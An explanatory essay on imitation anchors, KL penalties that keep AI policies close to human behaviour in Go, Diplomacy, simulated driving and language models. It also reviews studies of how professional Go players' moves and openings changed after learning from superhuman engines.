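# How people change after learning from superhuman AI, and whether human behaviour can still serve as a check on AI

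## What is an imitation anchor, and why compare an AI with people at all?

An imitation anchor is a model of human behaviour used to keep an AI system close to what people do. Either training penalises the system for departing from the model, or the system can choose only among actions sampled from it. Engineers use anchors to build game-playing programs and simulated drivers that can coordinate with people, and some safety researchers want to use them to keep capable systems from taking actions that no sensible person would take. A human-likeness metric makes the same comparison after training by scoring how closely a system's behaviour matches that of people. Both treat human behaviour as a standard that the AI has not shaped. But people learn from AI systems, which can move human behaviour towards that of the systems it is meant to check.

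A famous human-likeness score comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google wrote afterward that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". It gave no source for the figure beyond its own data. In a comment on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, attributes the number to AlphaGo's calculations.

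AlphaGo did contain a component suited to such a calculation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a "policy network" trained to predict human moves. Its training data came from a set of 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games played on the online server KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, a high level. On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. The paper covers the version that played Fan Hui, so the network behind the estimate for move 37 may have differed in its details.

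A single probability like this proves less than its fame suggests. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. People also play unlikely moves fairly often, because there are so many of them. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and if 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person will play one of them about once in fifty turns. A useful comparison between an AI and people therefore has to cover whole distributions of actions.

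### Measuring the distance from human behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The human reference distribution gives the probability that people in a stated group, at a stated time, take each action in a situation. The definition includes the group and the time because both affect the probabilities. AlphaGo's imitator learned from strong KGS players in the years before 2016. Records of beginners, or of professionals ten years later, would have produced a different network and a different probability for move 37.

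The surprise of an action is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference, measured in nats. An action that people take half the time has a surprise of 0.69 nats. Move 37, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a surprise of 9.21 nats.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) extends the idea from one action to a whole policy. It comes in two directions. For a single situation, with sums over all the possible actions *a*:

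KL(AI from human) = Σ AI(*a*) × ln[ AI(*a*) / human(*a*) ]

KL(human from AI) = Σ human(*a*) × ln[ human(*a*) / AI(*a*) ]

Both quantities are zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. KL(AI from human) is the average surprise of the AI's actions under the human reference, minus their average surprise under the AI's own policy. KL(human from AI) averages over people's actions instead.

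Suppose that a driver at a busy junction can either wait or push in. The table gives both divergences for four pairs of habits.

| People push in | The AI pushes in | KL(AI from human) | KL(human from AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In the top two rows, the AI has taken up something people hardly ever do. KL(AI from human) keeps growing as the human habit gets rarer, while KL(human from AI) levels off at 0.69. In the bottom two rows, the AI has nearly given up something people do half the time. There, KL(human from AI) keeps growing as the AI's habit gets rarer, while KL(AI from human) levels off at 0.69. So KL(AI from human) mainly penalises the AI for doing what people do not do, and KL(human from AI) mainly penalises it for failing to do what people do.

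### How to build an anchor

Engineers collect records of situations and what people did in them. They then fit an imitator, usually a neural network, by adjusting it to minimise the average surprise of the recorded actions. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. Minimising average surprise on human data amounts to minimising KL(human from imitator), because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the imitator. A good fit therefore means that the imitator covers what people did, but it limits much less strictly the small probabilities that the imitator gives to things people never did.

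The engineers next freeze the imitator and train the AI system for reward minus a penalty. Writing *r*(*a*) for the reward of an action and β for the weight of the penalty, the goal in one situation is to maximise

Σ AI(*a*) × *r*(*a*) − β × KL(AI from human)

where the imitator stands in for "human". This problem has an exact solution. Set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, and the result is ln AI(*a*) = ln human(*a*) + *r*(*a*)/β + a constant. In other words,

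AI(*a*) ∝ human(*a*) × exp( *r*(*a*) / β )

The AI's policy is the human policy reweighted towards actions with higher reward. A very large β leaves the human policy unchanged, while a β close to zero makes the AI pursue the highest reward almost regardless of what people would do. If an action's probability under the human policy is exactly zero, it stays at zero however high the reward.

Suppose people at the junction push in once in 10,000 times, and pushing in earns one unit of reward more than waiting. With β at 1, the exponential factor is 2.7 and the AI pushes in fewer than 3 times in 10,000. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the AI pushes in 69% of the time. The two actions are equally likely when pushing in earns 9.21 × β more reward than waiting, where 9.21 is the surprise of pushing in and the weight β is the extra reward needed per unit of surprise.

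If the designer penalises KL(human from AI) instead, the solution changes to

AI(*a*) = β × human(*a*) / ( *c* − *r*(*a*) )

where the constant *c* is larger than any reward on offer and makes the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the AI now pushes in 90% of the time. It would still do so if only one driver in a million ever pushed in, whereas under KL(AI from human) the one-in-a-million case falls to about 2%. A designer who wants to prevent what people would almost never do should choose KL(AI from human).

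### Go, chess and Diplomacy

AlphaGo used its imitator, the policy network, to guide its search, but nothing in the design kept the final move close to the human one. During the search, each candidate move received a bonus proportional to the probability the policy network gave it, and the bonus shrank each time the search tried that move again. The imitator therefore had more influence early in the search, and the program's own evaluations had more influence later. Silver and colleagues found that the imitator worked better in this role than a stronger network that had gone on to learn from self-play. They guessed that this was because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, said the goal was to beat the best human players, not just mimic them.

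*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats human-like play as a goal in itself. It builds on an earlier result that AlphaGo-style search approximately maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting policy. The implied direction is KL(human from AI), which penalises the AI only lightly for choosing actions that people rarely take. This is consistent with the search being able to choose move 37. By tuning the strength of the penalty, the researchers made programs that won more and predicted people better. In chess, they added search to Maia, a family of networks that imitate online players at given ratings. Accuracy at predicting players rated 1900 to 1999 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For professional Go games, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the versions with search also won more than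 85% of their games against the imitating networks alone.

For the board game Diplomacy, the same team wrote the penalty into the goal explicitly, as KL(AI from human), and named the method piKL. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, submit their orders simultaneously, and can hardly win without supporting one another's units. In the "no-press" variant they may not talk, so they signal intentions only through their moves. At one setting of the penalty's weight, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. But they were looking at playing strength and average prediction, and the junction example suggests that the direction of the penalty matters most for rare actions, which hardly affect such averages.

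Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended piKL from search to training. Their program, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself with a fixed human anchor. On each step of its calculation it sets action probabilities in proportion to

exp[ ( *Q*(*a*) + λ ln human(*a*) ) / ( κ + λ ) ]

where *Q* is the average reward so far, λ plays the part of β, and κ is a temperature that shrinks as the steps go on. As κ approaches zero, the rule becomes human(*a*) × exp( *Q*(*a*)/λ ), the solution given above.

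The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, so an even share of the points would be 14.3%. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. DORA, a program that had learned from self-play with no human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus outplays the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer, even though DORA had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where nobody needs to cooperate.

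Diplodocus used its anchor, the human model, mostly to predict the other players, and did not play much like it. It allowed for λ values of up to 0.1 when predicting what they would do, but after the opening turn it chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

Self-play drivers have a similar problem with conventions, because a reward for reaching a destination without crashing gives them no reason to prefer one side of the road. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) set out to create realistic simulated traffic for developing self-driving cars. They trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised their self-play agents for departing from the imitator's behaviour. In the training scenes, the agents' average displacement from the recorded human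 paths fell by about 60%, while the share that reached their goals fell by roughly one percentage point.

In a later, larger study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data such an anchor needs. They used nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, taking only the path of the recording vehicle, which an expert human driver was steering by hand. They fitted imitators to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of this driving, froze them, and trained new policies from scratch for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was KL(human from AI) with a weight of 0.075, calculated in the situations that the learning policy itself got into.

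The table compares policies in 10,000 unseen scenes in which all other road users repeat their recorded movements. "Success" means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Success | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 3-hour anchor | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
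| Imitation from the whole dataset (52 days) | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions to about a third. It hardly changed the overall success rate, because the anchored policies left the road about twice as often. The remaining collisions were milder, with 2.0% exceeding 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without an anchor. The anchored policies also took longer to finish a trip, averaging 64 time steps compared with 38 for the unanchored ones. They kept longer following distances and yielded at intersections.

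The 30-minute imitator drives badly by itself, with a success rate of 37% in the same kind of test. The policy trained against it evidently picked up some human habits and used the reward to correct the rest. This fits the direction of the penalty, KL(human from AI), which is large when the policy stops waiting where people wait. The penalty does little against an occasional manoeuvre that no person would attempt, so the −1 for crashing has to discourage those.

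The pure imitation system scored highest on a standard measure of realism for simulated traffic, but it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with the 30-minute anchor. It scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for the unanchored one. All of these results come from simulation, with replayed cars that cannot react, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to real roads.

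### The penalty on language models

Developers of language models have used the same device at a much larger scale. They train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to produce high-reward answers, subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models of the time were trained this way. The starting model is the anchor, and they analyse the direction KL(AI from starting model).

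Language models differ from the games in two ways. First, a language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the divergence for the whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences for the tokens. A system limited to a fixed number of nats can therefore spread them thinly across the answer or use nearly all of them in one place. Second, it is harder to say whose behaviour the anchor represents. AlphaGo's imitator represents KGS players in a certain band of ranks, whereas a starting model represents whoever wrote the training text, over however many years, which increasingly includes people who write with the help of language models.

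### Three purposes of an anchor

Engineers have also used KL penalties just to speed up learning, by giving a program sensible things to try first. When human behaviour is the standard, an anchor may be used for coordination with people, realism or safety, and the requirements for the human records differ with each purpose.

Diplodocus has to coordinate with the people it plays with, so its anchor has to match their habits, whether or not those habits are good. Similarly, a car should drive on the left in a country where everyone else does. If people change their conventions, the anchor should change too, whatever the reason.

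When the goal is realism, as in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulated traffic, the anchor has to match the people the simulation represents, including their mistakes, because a self-driving car will have to cope with those mistakes. Here too, it doesn't matter where the behaviour came from.

Safety is more demanding. Cohen and colleagues summarise the idea as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". If people practically never take some disastrous action, keeping KL(AI from human) small makes the AI unlikely to take it too, even when the action would earn more reward and nobody thought to forbid it. A quantilizer, which samples from the better-rewarded part of the human distribution instead of being penalised for departing from it, is meant to protect in the same way. Cohen and colleagues also prove that this protection can fail when an imitator is unsure what people would do in a new situation.

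Even with a perfect imitator, the argument works only if people's behaviour is acceptable, at least in the respects that matter. Cohen and colleagues require only that their "trusted" policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The behaviour must also not be a product of the AI. When people independently avoid an action, that is some evidence against it. But if they adopt it because an AI system did so first, its probability in new records rises and the penalty on it falls, even though nobody may have checked whether it is a good idea. AlphaGo's moves spread quickly. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reported that professionals were already playing some of them in official games by April 2017.

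## Did professional Go players get better after AlphaGo, and in which part of the game?

Professional Go players have made better moves since about 2017, as graded by today's engines, but almost all of the measured gain is in the first 50 moves of games that average more than 200. The records behind this finding are unusually good because archives hold the complete moves of professional games going back decades, and the rules ban engines during play. A change in the moves should therefore reflect what players learned beforehand.

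### Grading 5.8 million moves

The longest series comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They took 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 and graded each one with KataGo, an engine far stronger than any person. In every position KataGo chose its own preferred move. It then estimated the win rate, meaning the player's chance of winning, after its own move and after the human one. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion altogether. The quality of a human move is then

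quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's choice would give the player a 52% chance and the move actually played gives 49%, the score is 97. A player who finds KataGo's own move scores 100.

Shin and colleagues then estimated how each year affected quality, allowing for differences between players. The estimates stay almost flat for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected, and rise steeply after 2016 and 2017.

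They also measured novelty. In each game they looked for the first move that produced a sequence absent from every earlier game in the archive, and subtracted its move number from 60. If that was move 10, the game scored 50, so earlier novelty scores higher. The index should fall as the archive grows, because there are more sequences to repeat. It fell until superhuman engines arrived, then rose sharply.

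The table combines the two measures. It shows average move quality relative to ordinary moves played before superhuman AI, adjusted for the player and the move number.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as other moves. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play partly by encouraging players to explore, but the table supports this only weakly. Their definition gives each game just one novel move, so if that is one move in 60, novel moves directly account for about 3% of the total gain. Novel moves also remain slightly worse than ordinary ones. Novelty might still help indirectly by taking players into positions where old habits do not apply, but the study leaves open whether it caused any of the improvement.

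### The gain followed access to engines

A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that engines caused the change. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the years around the change, grading the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They used Leela Zero, a free engine that follows the published method of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. They divided the games at February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public what they consider its first engine stronger than the best professionals.

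Before that date, the average professional move lost 2.47 percentage points of win rate compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 31%. Over the 15 moves that each player makes in this phase, the difference adds up to 11 points. The improvement was gradual. The fitted trend starts at 0.2 points per move in the first full quarter after the release and rises by about 0.12 points a quarter. Mistakes that lost 10 points or more became about a third less common. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, had produced no improvement, so extra practice against a computer does not explain the change.

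Choi and colleagues had no records of who studied with engines, so they compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. An earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), found that players from China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players from Japan, although all three groups had scored similarly before 2017. Japan had hosted no AlphaGo match, and people there searched for AlphaGo on Google about a twentieth as much as people in China or South Korea. Older and Japanese players used engines too, so these differences probably understate the effect of access to an engine.

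South Korea's military service allows a cleaner comparison between players with and without access to AI. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used Leela Zero to grade 1.36 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Their measure, the Human-AI Gap, is 100 minus the quality score above. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and players on a base have neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. Those who were serving for at least six months when the engines appeared showed no significant improvement. After open-source engines arrived, the gap narrowed by 0.28 points more for players with access than for players in military service. Service itself does not seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015 had not fallen behind their colleagues.

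In the same data, the gap barely moved after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and fell only after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But Leela Zero displays only a win rate for each candidate move and a likely continuation, which is less than "reasoning" suggests. A simpler explanation is that players could now use Leela Zero to analyse any position from their own games, whereas DeepMind had given them a limited set of AlphaGo's games to study.

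### What happened after the opening

The Human-AI Gap starts small in a game, while the stones are far apart and hardly affect one another. It widens as fights break out and shrinks towards the end, when few sensible moves remain. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the gap narrowed in moves 1 to 50 after open-source engines appeared. For moves 51 to 140, where the gap was widest, the curves from before and after show no visible difference.

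Shin and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed version of that result, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), as their reason for stopping at move 60, so their 71-year series covers only about the first quarter of a typical game. Choi and colleagues looked further into the game and found that younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones in the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more when averaged over the first 180. Since the second figure includes the opening, the difference for moves 31 to 180 alone is roughly 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of the difference in the opening.

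*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay by Vazquez Nuñez on the forum LessWrong, concludes that professionals have memorised the engines' openings but have not become stronger. A separate post by a competitive player, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, gives the argument in detail, reinterpreting the published results without grading any new games. The player writes that the first 60 moves are almost never decisive. They consist largely of *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner or side that players learn by heart. The player estimates making at most five to ten real decisions before move 60 of a tournament game.

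Shin and colleagues anticipated the objection that players were just memorising AI moves, and tested for it. They excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found that the rest had also improved. The post argues in reply that an early position often offers more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that professionals know which ones the engines rate highly. A player who recalled the engine's third choice would count as having thought independently under this test.

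Move quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, but memorisation could still explain this. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a position that isn't in the archive, so nobody can have memorised the whole board. That would be good evidence against memorisation in chess, where the entire board matters from early on. In Go the corners hardly interact at first, so a position can be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. The post gives the example of a practice game that left an online database at move 7. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for the local position.

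The researchers also found that players' replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices had improved. The post responds that this departure is often a well-known alternative with a well-known reply.

These criticisms of the tests seem right to me, because the tests rule out memory of whole positions but not memory of local patterns. However, the criticisms do not establish that memory explains the gain. A fairer test would define novelty locally, by finding the first move that creates a corner pattern absent from the archive and checking whether players now answer such moves better than they did before 2016.

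The lack of improvement in the middle game is also only weak evidence that players learned shallowly, because openings may simply be easier to learn from an engine. Every game starts from an empty board, so players can use what they learn about a corner again in the next tournament. A position at move 100 almost never comes up again, and the engine's recommendation comes with no general principle that players could apply elsewhere. Shin, Kim and Kim similarly suggest that middle games may be too complex and too different from one another for players to extract new principles. Choi and colleagues add that the opening has too many options to work through, so players used to rely on convention there, and an engine can correct them most in that part of the game.

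A drop in win rate is also a poor guide to the size of a mistake, according to the post. White receives a fixed number of points, called *komi*, for moving second. On the author's computer, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 points lifts White's win rate on an empty board from 44% to 60%. A one-point mistake can therefore lower a player's win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points in an even game but barely change it in a lopsided one. This is the post's explanation for why opening mistakes look so large, but the same effect could also hide progress later in the game. If both players now open better, they probably reach move 60 in a closer game, where each mistake lowers the win rate more than it used to. They could be losing fewer points of territory in the middle game while the Human-AI Gap stays the same. Grading the moves in points instead of win rate would show whether this has happened.

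Whether players understand the new moves matters a good deal for their strength and for whether their agreement with an engine counts as independent evidence. It matters less for the human reference distribution, because a model trained to imitate professionals will learn whatever openings they play, even ones they don't understand.

### An engine as the judge

All of these studies use an engine to grade people, so a higher score can mean that players are making better moves, moves more like the engine's, or both. A player can be certain of a perfect score only by choosing the engine's own move.

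Some of the measured improvement could reflect professionals adopting Leela Zero's preferences rather than becoming stronger. Suppose that two opening moves are equally good in games between people, but Leela Zero rates one of them two points lower because of a quirk in its training. If professionals used to choose the lower-rated move half the time and then abandoned it, their average rated quality on that move would rise by one point without any gain in strength. That is more than the 0.756 points that Choi and colleagues measured. This may have happened in practice, because South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, which later graded the moves in two of the studies. Choi and colleagues also found that professionals matched its first choice more often after 2017. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of games from 2003 to 2021, reports a loss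 of diversity alongside the advance in knowledge.

Shin, Kim and Kim offer two checks on their measure. A 13-year-old professional confessed to using an engine in an online match in 2020, and her average gap in the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. This confirms that the measure detects copying, as expected. They also found that winners had smaller gaps than losers over roughly the first 150 moves, 3.43 points compared with 3.88. This follows almost automatically from how the gap is measured, because both players start with a win rate near 50% and the loser's has to fall towards zero. The result suggests that the engine's evaluations usually identify who is ahead by the middle of a game, but it does not show that playing the opening moves it rates highest makes much difference in games between people.

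If a player's 15 opening moves are one percentage point better on average, the player's chance of winning rises by 15 points by Leela Zero's estimate. In Choi and colleagues' regressions on actual results, the same improvement goes with a chance of winning only 2.6 points higher. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation does not adjust for how well the opponent opened. But a large gap is expected, because Leela Zero learned its win rates from games against itself, and people make bigger mistakes later that outweigh a small early lead. At 2.6 points per one-point improvement, the average gain of 0.756 points would mean roughly two extra wins per 100 games against an opponent who had not improved.

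Grading moves with a second, separately trained engine can help to distinguish better play from imitation. This has partly been done, since Shin and colleagues used KataGo where the other two teams used Leela Zero, and they too found a sharp improvement after 2016 and 2017. Professionals could not have been copying KataGo in 2017 and 2018, because its developer first described it in 2019. However, both engines learned by playing themselves, using closely related methods, and they may share biases that have little to do with winning against people. An engine with a very different training history would be a better test, provided that it was also stronger than the professionals it graded.

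One could also take the positions that players reached at move 50, before and after 2017, and have a model of pre-AlphaGo professionals play both sides from each position many times. The share of wins would measure how much the new openings help human players, without relying on an engine's evaluation.

Game results do not depend on an engine's rating of the moves, but if all professionals improve equally, nobody wins more often. The useful games are therefore those between players who study with engines and players who do so less or not at all. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. In a regression covering all their games, adjusted for rankings and each player's usual level, younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players', and better opening moves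 accounted for about a fifth of that rise. This is the best evidence in these studies that learning from engines helps players win. However, ageing could explain some of the shift, since a 17-year-old in 2015 was approaching their prime by 2019, while many older players were past theirs.

The players in military service could provide a similar test. Shin, Kim and Kim graded these players' moves with Leela Zero, which shows that access to engines changes how people play, but not how much it helps them win. The players' results against colleagues who had spent those months studying with engines would be better evidence of that. There is an early anecdote about results from Fan Hui, who played against AlphaGo before almost anyone else. Scientific American repeats a report from Wired that his world ranking "skyrocketed" after those games.

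Players' strength can also be measured by having them play against an engine, instead of having the engine rate their moves. Lantz reports in *go lives* that in 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean grandmaster who has trained with engines since 2017, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first and won the other two. Three games by one exceptional player prove little about the profession, and no professional from before AlphaGo played KataGo on the same terms. But if players repeated such matches every few years against the same saved version of the engine, the results would show whether people were getting stronger in absolute terms, including after move 60.

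## Have Go players come to play like the engines?

A stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from two edges of the board, does not fully secure the corner. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally beneath it, and will usually secure a small territory there while the first player builds a wall facing the centre. Go teachers long held that this exchange favoured the first player early in the game, when the wall has the most open space to influence. The professional Xu Ying recalls in The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) that teachers "would never allow" children to play at the 3-3 point so early. Xu was commenting on the first game between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Ke admitted that he was deliberately imitating AlphaGo. The early 3-3 invasion has since become an ordinary professional move.

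Hu Yuqing, a leading Chinese amateur, told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that nearly all professionals and strong amateurs use AI to prepare their openings and review their games. The late Nie Weiping, a Chinese grandmaster who installed an AI training system in his Go school, warned students that relying on it too heavily would make their openings alike.

One invasion is too little evidence to judge how much professional play as a whole has changed. Players could have abandoned old moves without playing more like one another, or come to play more like one another without playing more like the engines. Researchers have measured each of these changes in different ways, and their results appear inconsistent because they counted different moves.

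### How often professionals choose the engine's move

The most widely quoted match rates come from a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, South Korea's professional team competition. The rate was 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and 28.5% for the average player. Michelle Kim reported these figures in MIT Technology Review in February 2026, and Griffin (2026) repeats them in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. The rates mean little without the method, and Griffin does not say which engine the study used, how long it had for each position or which part of the game the study covered.

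There are also no comparable rates from before 2016. Many moves in Go are nearly forced, such as saving a large group that the opponent is about to capture, and a professional in 1980 would have agreed with an engine about those. Choi and colleagues' earlier study is better evidence of change, because it found that professionals matched Leela Zero's first choice more often after 2017 than before.

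Griffin also reports that many players say the first 50 moves are often identical to what AI suggests. That is hard to reconcile with an average match rate of 28.5% if the rate covers whole games. A professional game lasts about 215 moves, or 107 for each player, so the average player would match the engine about 31 times. If all 25 of the player's opening moves matched, only 6 of the remaining 82 would, which is too few given how many later moves are nearly forced. Players may be counting any move that the engine rates highly, or remembering the games in which both sides followed the engine longest.

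A match rate of 37.5% can also make a player look less like an engine than he is. When several moves are almost equally good, an engine's first choice may change if it searches a little longer, and a second engine may choose another move. The highest match rate to expect from a player is therefore the rate at which two strong engines agree on the same positions, which could be well below 100%.

### Opening moves since 1600

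*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studies change in human play without using an engine to judge it. It covers 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, all without handicap stones. Beheim rotated and reflected the boards so that equivalent openings counted as one, then recorded each player's first move. Of nearly 17,000 possible pairs of first moves, 256 appear in these games, and eight of those account for 90% of the games.

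To measure diversity, Beheim calculated

effective number of openings = exp( −Σ *p* ln *p* )

where *p* is the share of games that begin with a given pair of moves. The quantity inside the brackets is the average surprise of the players' openings under their own distribution. If players used eight openings equally often, the effective number would be 8. If they used one of the eight almost all the time, it would be close to 1. Over the whole archive it is 11.1. A year with more surviving games would tend to contain more rare openings, so Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results.

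The diversity of professionals' first two moves rose in the 1970s and early 1980s, then declined to a low in 1996 and a lower one in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose moderately once superhuman engines arrived, so by this narrow measure professionals have not become more alike since they had engines to learn from.

Beheim also measured how much the openings changed from each year to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the average, M, of two distributions P and Q and calculates

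½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

The result is zero when the two years are identical and, unlike KL divergence, is the same whichever year comes first. It spiked in 2018 and later returned to its level before AlphaGo. The results for moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. Beheim concludes that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption.

"Short-lived" is true of the speed of change, but a low year-to-year divergence does not mean that players have gone back to their old openings. Suppose that half of all games start with a certain opening, that its share falls to 10% over two years, and that it then stays there:

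| Year | Share of games | Divergence from the previous year | Divergence from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 0.102 |

The third column returns to zero when the change ends, but the fourth stays at its highest value because the change has not been reversed. An imitation anchor built in year 1 would be just as out of date in year 5 as in year 3. One could find the lasting change in Go by comparing every year since 2016 with the pooled openings of, say, 2011 to 2015. Beheim has published the analysis code, so this would take little extra work.

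Two of Beheim's other analyses do compare whole eras. One is a tree of common openings down to the seventh move. A few rare branches reappeared after 2016, but the main families stayed the same. The other is a map of games based on their first 50 moves, where two games are close together if it takes few insertions, deletions and substitutions to turn one list of moves into the other. Games since 2016 form no new clusters.

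These comparisons are good evidence that engines did not overturn the general layout of the opening. They are much less sensitive to changes within a corner, because the clusters on the map largely follow the first three moves. A game from 2020 can begin with both players on 4-4 points, as in 1990, and continue with a 3-3 invasion at move 7. The invasion would not change Beheim's count of first moves, and it would shift the game only slightly on the map, within an old cluster. Beheim acknowledges that AI has modified and improved many well-known sequences.

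### Sequences in the corner

Choi and colleagues examined those sequences in *The dual edges of AI*. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where fighting starts. They found such patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and compared each pattern's share before and after Leela's public release in February 2017.

The five patterns that professionals used most before the release quickly fell out of favour. Of the five they used most afterwards, only one had been at all common before. The leading new pattern's share rose from almost zero to 18.7% shortly after the release. For an imitation anchor, the surprise of playing all eight moves of that pattern fell to 1.68 nats, from a value too high to estimate reliably from the older records.

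Professionals also came to play much more alike. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then as much as 37% after the release. Choi and colleagues also calculated the chance that two patterns drawn at random are the same, which rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

This is compatible with the modest rise in diversity that Beheim found, since players can vary their first two moves a little more while handling each corner in fewer ways. It is also compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found over the same period, because their index rises when professionals take up new sequences, even if they all take up the same ones and so play more like their contemporaries.

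The strongest players converged the most. Among the top tenth of professionals, the ten leading patterns rose from 4% of those used in 2003 to 66.8% by 2021. Among the bottom tenth, they rose from 2.5% to 52.6%. Choi and colleagues infer that it takes great skill to learn from an engine that provides no explanations. Hu Yuqing similarly told Xinmin Weekly that engines are of little help to amateurs of 4 dan and below, who cannot make sense of bare win rates and recommended moves. Age could account for some of the difference among professionals, though, because high-ranked players tend to be younger and younger players probably study with engines more.

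Whatever the reason, engines have changed the openings of top professionals more than those of weaker ones. A designer who models the best players because their judgement seems most reliable will therefore get a model that reflects more of the engines' influence.

Professionals may have come to play like the engines, or only like one another. Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns leave the two players closer to an even chance of winning, as rated by an AI program. This shows that the program rates the patterns well, but not how often an engine would play them. One could test this directly by having an engine play itself many thousands of times from an empty board, counting its corner patterns, and calculating the KL divergence between that distribution and the professionals' for each year. An engine that chose among ten patterns about equally often would still differ a good deal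 from professionals who had settled on three of them.

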